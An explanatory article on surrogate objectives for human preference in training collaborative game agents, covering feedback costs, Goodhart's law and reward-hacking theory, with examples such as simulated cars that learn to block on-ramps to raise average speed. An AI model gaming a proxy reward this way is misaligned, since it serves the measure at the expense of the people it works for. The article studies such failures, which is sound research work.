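# Surrogate objectives for human preference in training collaborative AI agents

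## Why training with people in the loop is impractical

A surrogate objective for human preference is a quantity that a computer can calculate without asking anyone, and that a learning agent maximizes in place of people's judgement of the agent. A collaborative agent is a program that shares a task with a person. For example, it partners them in a card game, cooks in the same simulated kitchen, or answers their questions in a conversation. Its value depends partly on results and partly on whether the person wants to keep working with it, which only the person can report. Researchers look for surrogates because the agent needs far more practice than people can provide.

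### How reward turns into behaviour

The usual training method for game-playing agents is reinforcement learning, which works as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation (the cards it can see, say), picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, nowadays a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. At first the network's weights are random and so are the moves. After a batch of play the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which brought more reward than expected become more probable and the others less so, and the loop starts again. The algorithm pushes one quantity upward, the expected return, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define in effect as

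J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all the ways a game can go. In a fully cooperative game, every player receives the same reward. The agent learns which moves are good through repeated trials, using only the reward.

Designers of game-playing agents mostly use the game score as the reward and train the agent with a copy of itself as the partner, which is called self-play. This takes little effort because the program that runs the game also calculates the score. But the score doesn't measure what a partner thinks of the agent. In 2021 MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, described an experiment in which people played the card game Hanabi with a learned agent that had set a record for play with unfamiliar AI partners. The participants found the agent unpredictable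 and untrustworthy, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well. People who feel that way about a partner may ignore its signals, override it or switch it off, and so not benefit from its skill.

If the partner's judgement is to shape the agent's behaviour, it has to enter the reward. One can write the reward at each step as

r = r_task + λ · r_partner

where λ sets how much the partner's judgement weighs against the score. The game program supplies the first term. A person has to supply the second, all through training, unless something else can stand in for the person.

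In a 2022 article presenting a new training method for Hanabi agents, MIT Lincoln Laboratory researcher Ross Allen said developers cannot have people report what pleases and annoys them throughout training, because that "would take millions of hours and personalities". He hoped for "some kind of quantifiable proxy for human preference" and suggested diversity among an agent's training partners as one possible proxy. The article described the link between scores with other AI agents and human preference as still a hypothesis.

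### Two games and a questionnaire

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and earns a point for every card added, so 25 is a perfect score. Players see their partners' hands but never their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Discarding a card restores a token. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it loses the third. Under the published rules the team then scores zero, although Hu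 and colleagues, like many other researchers, let it keep the points it had.

There are too few hints to identify every card the team needs, so good players read meaning into the choice of hint. Suppose a partner points out a single red card when the red stack is still empty. The hint gives only the colour, but the player can infer that the card is the red 1, because the partner would have little reason to single out any other red card. A shared meaning like this, which the rules do not fix, is called a convention. Regular partners develop conventions together. Two copies of an agent also develop them in self-play, but those conventions may make no sense to a person.

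Researchers use a simplified simulator of Overcooked, a video game set in a shared kitchen. In the version used in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), two cooks move about a grid. They put three tomatoes in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, fetch a dish and carry the soup to a delivery point. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. The cooks can see each other but cannot talk, and the hard part is moving around each other and dividing the work. One of the five kitchens is a ring, where the cooks do equally well if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but block each other if they go in opposite directions.

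To find out how people judge an agent, researchers ask them after they have played with it. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, analysed 241 people who played two-player Hanabi on a website, four games with one agent and then four with another, without knowing which agents these were. After each block of four games the participants marked how far they agreed with eight statements, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers to six of the statements add up to what the study calls the teamwork rating:

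- the bot and I have good teamwork
- I understand the bot's intentions
- the bot understands my intentions
- I trust the bot to do the right thing
- the bot is predictable
- the team would perform well in a future game

Siu and colleagues give the sum a range of 0 to 35, although six seven-point answers counted from zero could total 36. At the end, participants compared their two partners on seven more questions, such as which one they preferred, trusted more or found easier to work with. Strouse and colleagues used only comparisons. After every two episodes, each with a different partner, participants stated their preference on a five-point scale. Rating agents individually puts many agents on one scale, but one person's "agree" may be another's "strongly agree". Comparisons avoid this problem but only rank partners that the same person has met.

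### The cost in hours

Participants in the 2025 Hanabi study each took roughly 30 to 90 minutes for eight games, including instructions and questionnaires, or about 4 to 11 minutes per game. At this pace, ten million games would take 0.6 to 1.9 million person-hours.

Published training runs allow the same calculation with actual figures instead of the round ten million. Bard and colleagues trained one type of agent, Rainbow, for 100 million turns, the limit they set for methods that learn from comparatively little experience. Another type, the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent or ACHA, had 20 billion turns for each learner. To convert turns into games, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) provide an average length of 65.45 turns, from the 1,858 two-player games between people published with *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk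 Aversion* (2026) reports 30 million steps per training run even for a smaller Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. In Overcooked, Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps, and their human participants played 300 steps in one minute.

| Training run | Practice | The same in human games | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, round figure | 10 million games | 10 million | 0.6–1.9 million |
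| Cut-down Hanabi, one agent | 30 million turns | not comparable | 29,000–86,000 |
| Hanabi, Rainbow | 100 million turns | 1.5 million | 95,000–290,000 |
| Hanabi, one ACHA learner | 20 billion turns | 306 million | 19–57 million |
| Overcooked, one agent | 1 billion steps | 3.3 million one-minute episodes | 56,000 |

The Hanabi figures are rough and could be too high or too low. The 30 to 90 minutes include reading and form-filling, which a regular player would skip, but the shortest sessions probably came from teams that ran out of lives well before turn 65. In self-play, both seats train the same network, whereas a person in one seat would halve the agent's share of the turns. Corrections like these might double or halve a figure, but even half of 100,000 hours would be impractical.

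Allen's "millions of hours" is therefore right for the heaviest training but about ten times too high for the lighter runs. Strouse and colleagues paid participants an average of $10.74, including bonus, for a session of 20 one-minute episodes. At that rate, a billion steps would cost about $1.8 million, which a large company could afford once. But developing an agent takes many training runs. Strouse and colleagues repeated most of their methods with five random seeds, the two-player comparison on cut-down Hanabi used 20 separately trained agents, and ACHA trained populations of 30 to 50 learners. Trying another value of λ also means training again from scratch.

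Computers play much faster than people. Bard and colleagues put their Hanabi simulator at about 0.1 milliseconds per turn, so it can produce 100 million turns in under three hours. Training Rainbow on that many turns took about a week on one graphics processor. A thousand people playing eight hours a day would need 12 to 36 days to play as many turns, and six and a half to twenty years to play enough for one ACHA learner. Existing collections of human games are also far too small. Dizdarević and colleagues gathered 101,096 two-player games from a popular Hanabi site. At the average length of the published sample, that is 6.6 million turns, or about a fifteenth of the number used to train Rainbow.

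### What money does not remove

Human players are hard to recruit and keep. Bard and colleagues name fatigue among the reasons why human performance in Hanabi is hard to measure, and they noticed that players in online game rooms often leave once a perfect score is out of reach. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which tested Hanabi agents with strangers online, mentions the difficulty of recruiting enough people "with good intent" and the work of arranging anonymous matches. Volunteers also take part very unevenly. *The Convention Gap* (2026) analyses a dataset in which 228 people played 2,040 games with one of three AI agents. The median participant played two games, while two participants accounted for 53 percent of all the cards played by people, so an agent trained on this data would learn mainly to suit those two.

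The tedium would be worst at the beginning. In Siu and colleagues' study, an agent that picked legal moves at random averaged 1.2 points out of 25 when paired with a copy of itself. An untrained network plays at about that level. A person would have to play with it until it improved, while still rating it carefully.

People also adapt to the agent. To guard against this in their experiments, Hu and colleagues alternated which of two bots a person met first, and Siu and colleagues left the first game with each agent out of their analysis. One Overcooked participant remarked that working out a strategy took quite some time with some partners but almost none with others. A good experimental design can balance out such effects, but in training they distort the reward, because the same move can earn a poor rating in the first week and a good one in the third, after the person has learned how to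 interpret it. The ratings don't show whether the agent or the person improved. Siu and colleagues also point out that people who lose trust in a partner change their effort or strategy. The agent is then training with someone who plays differently.

People also differ in what Allen calls "personalities". In the 2022 Hanabi tests, the AI agents generally worked better with non-expert players, while experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts, although each group played few games and the margins of error were wide. In the laboratory's 2021 experiment, participants who called themselves experts gave up on the learned agent more often. Tastes differ even in a game as simple as Overcooked. One participant thought it most efficient when the partner chose a role and stuck to it, and another preferred partners who accepted the tomatoes and plates they were handed. To account for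 these differences, the agent would need to play with more people, each for long enough to form an opinion of it, because more hours with the same few people would not help.

Even a tireless and consistent person would give the algorithm little to learn from. In Siu and colleagues' study, each teamwork rating covers four games. At 65 turns a game, half of them the agent's, the algorithm must spread one rating over about 130 moves without knowing which of them pleased or irritated the person. The whole study of 241 people yields 482 of these ratings. Participants could also press a button to mark the agent's last move as questionable. This feedback is much more detailed, but it records only complaints and depends on the person's attention at every turn.

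### Where people can stay in the loop

Robot learning is the standard counterexample. A person watches a robot arm try to push a plug into a socket, takes over when the arm goes wrong, and then returns control to it. With these corrections, an arm can learn a narrow task within hours. Corrections speed up learning because each one contains the right action, whereas a reward only grades the action the robot took. A few demonstrations at the start also let the robot skip the phase of acting at random. A camera or sensor can check whether the plug is in, so the person can guide the arm instead of scoring its attempts.

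The person with the robot is also outside the task, because the plug and the socket behave the same whoever holds the controls. A human Hanabi partner is part of the task and can lose patience. The right hint depends on how that partner will read it, so a person who corrected an agent's every hint would teach it their own conventions, which would suit the two of them but might confuse the next player.

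An agent also needs far fewer games if it knows a good deal before practice begins. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) took a small language model, already trained on large amounts of text, and trained it further on two sets of Hanabi records with 1,520 and 560 games. Its performance rose by up to 156 percent. At 4 to 11 minutes a game, one person could play through all of these in some 130 to 390 hours. The enormous totals above apply to agents that learn from nothing, so they are a weaker argument against human involvement in training language models. However, a language model, not a person, graded the candidate moves in this work, and a person would need much longer to grade every option on every turn than to play. The grades also measured how useful a move was in the game, not whether a partner would like it.

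Developers of language-model assistants save people's time in another way, by collecting a limited number of human judgements and fitting a network, called the reward model, to predict more of them. People then take part before the assistant is trained rather than throughout its training, and the reward model's output serves as the surrogate objective.

### Four questions for any candidate

A surrogate for the partner's judgement can fail in four ways, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

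1. Can a computer calculate it without people? The score of a team made up of a person and an agent is a perfectly objective number, but somebody has to play the games. Siu and colleagues report it only as a reference for their other measurements.

2. Does it track people's judgement across agents? One well-liked agent with a high value proves little. People have to rate a range of agents, and the ratings have to rise and fall with the measure among the competent ones too, not just between a hopeless agent and the rest.

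3. Does it still track their judgement after an agent has maximized it? Training favours any behaviour that raises the number, including behaviour that no agent in the earlier ratings ever showed. Suppose people like partners whose moves are varied. An agent that maximized variety and nothing else would end up choosing its moves at random. To settle the matter researchers have to train the agent and then let people play with it.

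4. Does it give a usable learning signal? The number has to differ between slightly better and slightly worse behaviour, and it has to arrive soon enough after a move for the algorithm to connect the two. A count of some rare blunder stays at zero in nearly every game once an agent is competent. An average over thousands of games with a hundred different partners may be informative, but an algorithm that had to wait for it before every adjustment would learn very slowly.

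## Theory: maximizing a measure that only correlates with what people want

If a measure correlates with people's judgement across a set of finished agents, picking the highest scorer from that set is fairly safe. Training an agent to raise the score is riskier, because the agent can learn behaviour not seen in that set, where the correlation may not hold.

### Picking the best of a finished set

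Suppose a developer has n trained agents and a surrogate score for each, but no human ratings. Let s be the surrogate score and t the true value, meaning how much people would like the agent. Rescale both so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across agents, and assume that they are jointly normal (bell-shaped) with correlation r. Then

t = r·s + e

where e is the part of people's judgement that the surrogate misses. It averages zero whatever the value of s, so an agent with surrogate score s has an expected true value of r·s. The expected true value of the top scorer is therefore r times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

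| Agents to choose from | Winner's expected surrogate score | True value, r = 0.3 | True value, r = 0.5 | True value, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.92 |

If the measure correlates with human preference at r = 0.3, the highest-scoring of 100 agents is expected to be 2.5 standard deviations above average on the measure but only 0.75 standard deviations above average on preference. About one time in five, people would like it less than the average agent. With r = 0.5, that risk falls to about one in twelve.

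A developer could also ask people to rate three agents picked at random and keep the favourite. If the ratings were free of noise, the expected gain would be 0.85. Screening a hundred agents with an r of 0.3 therefore gains slightly less than noise-free ratings of three agents, and screening them with an r of 0.5 gains about as much as noise-free ratings of six. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.22 at r = 0.3, whereas raising r to 0.5 with the original hundred adds 0.50.

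In this model, harder selection never does harm, but the gain is smaller than the scores indicate. This result depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows this using a measure that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the damage is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than extremely good agents, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top values.

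Ratios are an obvious source of such errors. Suppose a developer ranks Hanabi agents by points per hint. A good agent that scores 20 points with 16 hints gets 1.25, while a poor agent that scores 5 points with one hint gets 5. The more agents the developer screens, the more likely it is that an agent like the second will rank first.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

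The mildest form is regressional Goodhart, which the table above illustrates. A high score reflects partly merit and partly luck, so the winner turns out worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The remedy is to discount the score, which for jointly normal quantities means multiplying it by r. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes into a range where the relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between the two forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and says extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp.

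In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how language models over-optimize learned rewards, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length correlates with quality, but selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy manipulates the measure. The paper does not cover this case because its models were too weak for such strategies, and it notes that its results might not hold for stronger models.

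### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised mortality

Drug trials often rely on a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In one well-known case, a surrogate failed for patients who had survived a heart attack. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, causing extra beats in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping properly. A drug that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

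The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, begun in 1987, tested this. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, the trial randomly assigned flecainide, encainide or a placebo to 1,498 patients, who had all had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but in 1989 an interim analysis found more deaths among patients taking them than among those on placebo, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a successor trial with a third drug ended in 1992 for the same reason.

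The surrogate and the outcome can be compared in a much smaller trial of a related drug, lorcainide. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* uses the figures from Cowley and colleagues, who gave lorcainide to 48 patients with a suspected heart attack and a placebo to 47.

| | Lorcainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe arrhythmias in week 6, among patients with recordings | 2 of 24 (8%) | 13 of 34 (38%) |
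| Deaths by week 6 | 9 of 48 (19%) | 1 of 47 (2%) |

Cowley and colleagues concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmias, but added that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. Ten patients died in total, so the size of the effect on survival is very uncertain. The rhythm figures also exclude patients who died, so a drug that killed the patients with the worst arrhythmias would appear more effective.

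This is partly causal Goodhart. A damaged heart causes both extra beats and deaths, and a drug that removes the beats leaves the damage in place. That alone would only make the drugs useless. The extra deaths came from fatal arrhythmias that the drugs themselves provoked in these hearts, an effect that data on untreated patients couldn't have revealed.

*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply, and argues that guideline writers extended the ban to other heart conditions without relevant data. If so, doctors generalized too far twice, first from untreated patients to treated ones and then from one kind of damaged heart to others.

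### A definition of reward hacking

Training an agent, like treating a patient, creates conditions that the original data did not cover. To make this precise, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the trained agent with a reference policy, called the base policy. For a language model, the base policy is the model before reward training. For a game-playing agent, it could be a program that imitates human players.

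Laidlaw and colleagues calculate the correlation between surrogate and true reward over the situation-action pairs that the reference policy produces, weighting each pair by how often it occurs and giving later steps less weight. If this correlation is some r above zero, they call the surrogate an r-correlated proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

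The definition needs both the correlation and the reference policy. Without the correlation, maximizing the exact opposite of what people want could count as reward hacking, even though that measure was never a reasonable stand-in. The reference policy provides an agreed level below which a mediocre result counts as a failure.

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars move among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the surrogate is average speed. When the self-driving cars behave like typical human drivers, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. But cars trained only to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway flowing freely while the cars behind them on the ramp stood still indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the original correlation contained no information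 about it.

### How much true gain the correlation guarantees

The definition leads to a lower limit on the true gain. Let s and t now stand for the surrogate and the true reward of a single action in a single situation, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over everything the reference policy meets. Then one can write

s = r·t + u

where u is the part of the surrogate that has nothing to do with the true reward. It has mean 0, is uncorrelated with t, and has variance 1 − r², because the two parts together must have variance 1. Now average each term over what the trained policy meets, and call the averages Δs, Δt and Δu. The reference averages are all zero, so these are the changes that training has brought about:

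Δs = r·Δt + Δu, and therefore Δt = (Δs − Δu) / r

The danger lies in Δu, because training can raise the surrogate through u and leave the true reward where it was or lower. How large Δu can get depends on how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. A standard measure of this is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (p_new − p_ref)² / p_ref

where p_new and p_ref are the frequencies of a situation-action pair under the two policies, and the sum runs over all pairs. Something that rises from 20 to 29 percent of the agent's behaviour adds 0.04 to χ². Something that rises by the same nine points from 1 percent adds 0.81. If the reference policy never does it at all, χ² is infinite.

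By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be, Δu is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Substituting this gives

Δt ≥ (1/r) · (Δs − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

which is the bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove, by the same inequality. It covers any policy that stays within situations and actions the reference policy sometimes produces. The table works it out for a policy that has moved by χ² = 1. All gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy.

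| With χ² = 1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gain needed before the bound is above zero | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Bound on the true gain if the surrogate gain is 0.8 | −0.51 | 0.40 |
| Bound on the true gain if the surrogate gain is 1, the maximum | 0.15 | 0.63 |

The surrogate gain cannot exceed √χ², which is 1 here. At r = 0.3 this leaves a very narrow window: unless training converts at least 95 percent of the possible shift into surrogate gain, the true reward may have fallen. At r = 0.9 there is much more room. The factor 1/r in the formula seems to favour poor surrogates, but the last row shows that the best guarantee grows with r. (Laidlaw and colleagues describe it at one point as decreasing, which their own lemma contradicts.)

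The bound is somewhat pessimistic about the size of the gain. Splitting t instead of s, and subtracting the part of the shift that the surrogate gain already accounts for, gives a tighter limit:

Δt ≥ r·Δs − √((1 − r²)·(χ² − Δs²))

In the best case, where Δs equals √χ², the true gain is exactly r times the surrogate gain, as it was when choosing among finished agents. But both limits rise above zero at the same surrogate gain, so the tighter limit does not make up for a weak surrogate.

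The r in these formulas is a correlation across the situations and actions met by one policy. In the Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, correlations are across people's ratings of several agents, so it would be a mistake to put a correlation from that kind of study into the formulas. A measure can be useful for comparing agents but useless for comparing one agent's moves, or the reverse. For example, the average length of an agent's games might separate popular agents from unpopular ones, but it would give every move within a game the same value. To estimate the r in the bound, researchers would need people's judgements of individual moves by one agent. The Hanabi study's button for marking questionable moves comes closest to collecting these.

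The theorem also assumes that the true reward is a fixed function of situation and action. With a human partner, this holds only if the "situation" includes the partner's current trust in the agent. The reference policy must then have interacted with partners who had that level of trust.

### Staying close to the reference policy

The bound suggests training a policy to maximize the surrogate minus a penalty proportional to √χ². A weaker correlation requires a heavier penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated χ² by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and tried the method in several simulators. Besides the traffic task, these included setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, with a surrogate that ignored political downsides, and dosing insulin, with a surrogate that prioritized saving money. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where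 higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on surrogate alone | Surrogate with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In traffic and insulin dosing, training on the penalized surrogate achieved most of what training on the true reward did, but in the pandemic task it gained little. These are best-case results, because each task used the penalty strength that turned out to give the most true reward. A developer who cannot measure the true reward has to guess the strength or estimate r.

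Developers of language-model assistants already use such a penalty, but they usually apply it to the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in tasks with many steps, no penalty on actions can guarantee an improvement. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions, while the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. In the insulin and pandemic tasks, penalties on actions produced almost no improvement over the reference policy. For an assistant that gives a single answer to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same. A game of Hanabi is closer to the insulin case, since an unusual hint early on can lead to positions the reference agent would hardly ever reach.

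A drawback of staying close to the reference policy is that the bound gives no guarantee for a way of playing that the reference never shows, even if people would prefer it. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, so a developer who insisted on the guarantee would have to leave the agent unchanged.

### Why almost every surrogate is hackable

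A stricter requirement than correlation is that a surrogate be safe to maximize without any penalty. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot is rewarded for only the attic and the bedroom, the surrogate is unhackable. If it is rewarded for only the attic, it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner values those two together twice as much. Rewarding every room equally can also be harmless when their true values differ. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, an equal reward never leads the robot to prefer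 a worse result. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot prefers cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the kitchen, although together they are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

The robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. A neural network's action probabilities can vary by tiny amounts, so its possible policies form a continuous space. Skalse and colleagues prove that in such a space, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

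A policy's expected return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards, so each reward function defines one direction of steepest improvement. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change to the policy raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Such changes still exist if we consider only policies that already do well on the surrogate, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

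For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable surrogate that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This is consistent with choosing among finished agents being comparatively safe, but it does not guarantee that a given developer's surrogate is unhackable.

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists for every surrogate that is not a perfect copy of human preference, but training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It also counts cases in which the surrogate falls and the true reward rises. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable in this sense because the robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change. In practice, how often failures occur matters more than whether they are possible. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built surrogates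 by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition based on correlation and notes that it is less demanding.

### An accurate reward can still teach slowly

Even an accurate surrogate can fail if it gives the algorithm too little information to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in language models trained on the output of a reward model. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks in the right order. But training also depends on how far apart the rewards are, which accuracy doesn't measure. If all the answers the language model is likely to give earn nearly the same reward, hardly any of them stands out, and training barely changes the language model.

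Razin and colleagues measure the spread with the reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn at random from the model. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the surrogate, even if the surrogate is perfectly accurate. The proof assumes exact calculations and infinitely small training steps, so the researchers also ran experiments.

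The researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on six reward models in turn. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward, so no people took part. Five of the reward models had been trained on different mixtures of data and ranked between 59 and 66 percent of the language model's own answers correctly. The researchers made the sixth from the true reward, keeping its ranking but shrinking the differences between scores. The sixth model ranked every answer correctly, but its variance was 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and training on it raised the true reward much more slowly.

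Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Early in training, some of the inaccurate reward models worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.26. Over longer runs, though, the gains from a surrogate levelled off sooner and could reverse.

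When a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the ranking matters, so the variance of the reward is irrelevant and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. But in training, the same reward model can suit one language model and not another, because the variance depends on which answers the language model is likely to give. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four publicly available reward models, finding that the one that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between language models. One of the four had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it raised its own reward the most, but it ranked answers poorly and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

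## Tests among AI agents alone: self-play and cross-play scores

The candidate surrogate objective that is easiest to measure is the game score an agent earns with another program as its partner. The score depends heavily on the partner, which can be a copy of the agent, an agent from another run of the same training method, or an agent trained with a different method.

Let J(a, b) be the average score when agent a takes the first seat in a two-player game and agent b the second. Suppose a developer runs one training method n times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the network's initial weights and other chance events in training. This produces agents a₁ to aₙ. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the two most common scores in effect as

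self-play = (1/n) · Σ J(aᵢ, aᵢ)

cross-play = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ J(aᵢ, aⱼ), over all pairs with i ≠ j

In a square table with one row and one column per agent, the self-play score is the average of the diagonal, and the cross-play score is the average of all other cells. A large gap between the two means that the agents rely on habits that only their own copies share.

The second formula gives intra-algorithm cross-play, since all the agents come from one method. For inter-algorithm cross-play, the partners b₁ to bₘ come from other methods:

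inter-algorithm cross-play = 1/(2nm) · Σ [ J(aᵢ, bₖ) + J(bₖ, aᵢ) ], over all i and k

*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) points out a weakness in each kind of score. Intra-algorithm scores don't show whether the agents can work with anything trained differently. Inter-algorithm scores depend on which other methods the tester happened to include.

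### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues use a game to show why self-play scores mislead. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pick the same lever, they win its payoff, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the 1-point levers, depending on chance early in training, and gets a perfect self-play score of 1. A second training run also settles on a 1-point lever, but the two runs choose the same one only one time in nine, so the expected cross-play score is 0.11. If both had chosen the 0.9-point lever, they would have scored 0.9 with any partner who reasoned the same way. Self-play training never settles on that lever because it scores lower than the others during training.

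The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, like the nine equal levers. A pair of agents can agree that a blue hint means "play your leftmost card", but a red hint would work just as well, and the convention can differ between training runs. In one pairing that Hu and colleagues examined, one agent used a hint of a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner, from a separate run, understood the same hint as "play your second card".

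### Training for unfamiliar partners

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes what the agent maximizes. Instead of J(a, a), its score with a copy, the agent maximizes

the average of J(a, φ(a)) over all symmetries φ

A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rules and the scores unchanged. In the lever game, it swaps the 1-point levers among themselves. In Hanabi, it permutes the five colours in one of 120 ways. Before each training game, the program draws a separate permutation for each player, so a red hint about red cards for one player may appear to the other as a blue hint about blue cards. Each player still sees a consistent game, but a secret convention that relies on the colour blue fails most of the time, so the agents learn not to use it. In the lever game, a 1-point lever earns only 1/9 of a point on average during training, while the 0.9 lever still earns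 0.9, so the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever.

Hu and colleagues prove that two designers who can agree on a training method but not on labels do best if both use Other-Play. The proof doesn't cover a human partner, who has not trained with the method. Other-Play also leaves some odd conventions in place. One of their agents learned that any colour hint means "play your fifth card", a convention that works under every permutation of the colours.

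Off-Belief Learning removes conventions altogether and then lets some of them back in. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, distinguish the facts that a hint reveals under the rules, which they call grounded information, from whatever a convention adds to them. The training works as follows:

1. Fix a starting policy, π₀, that picks its moves at random.
2. Train a network to guess a player's hidden hand from what the player has seen, assuming that π₀ made all the earlier moves. A random player hints without regard to which cards are useful, so the network can learn nothing from a hint beyond what the rules guarantee.
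3. At each turn, draw a hand from the network's guesses and put it in place of the real one. From there, simulate the agent's move and its partner's reply, with the partner following the new policy π₁ that is being trained.
4. Use the points from this simulation, plus an estimate of the points still to come, to judge the move and adjust π₁.

The value of a move m after a history h is therefore

Q(m | h) = E[ r + V(next position) ]

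where the hidden cards follow the network's guesses under π₀, r is the immediate reward, and V is the expected score if both players continue with π₁. The agent treats the past as random and the future as competent. It reads no hidden meaning into its partner's earlier hints, but it still learns to give useful hints, because it expects the partner to act sensibly on the facts.

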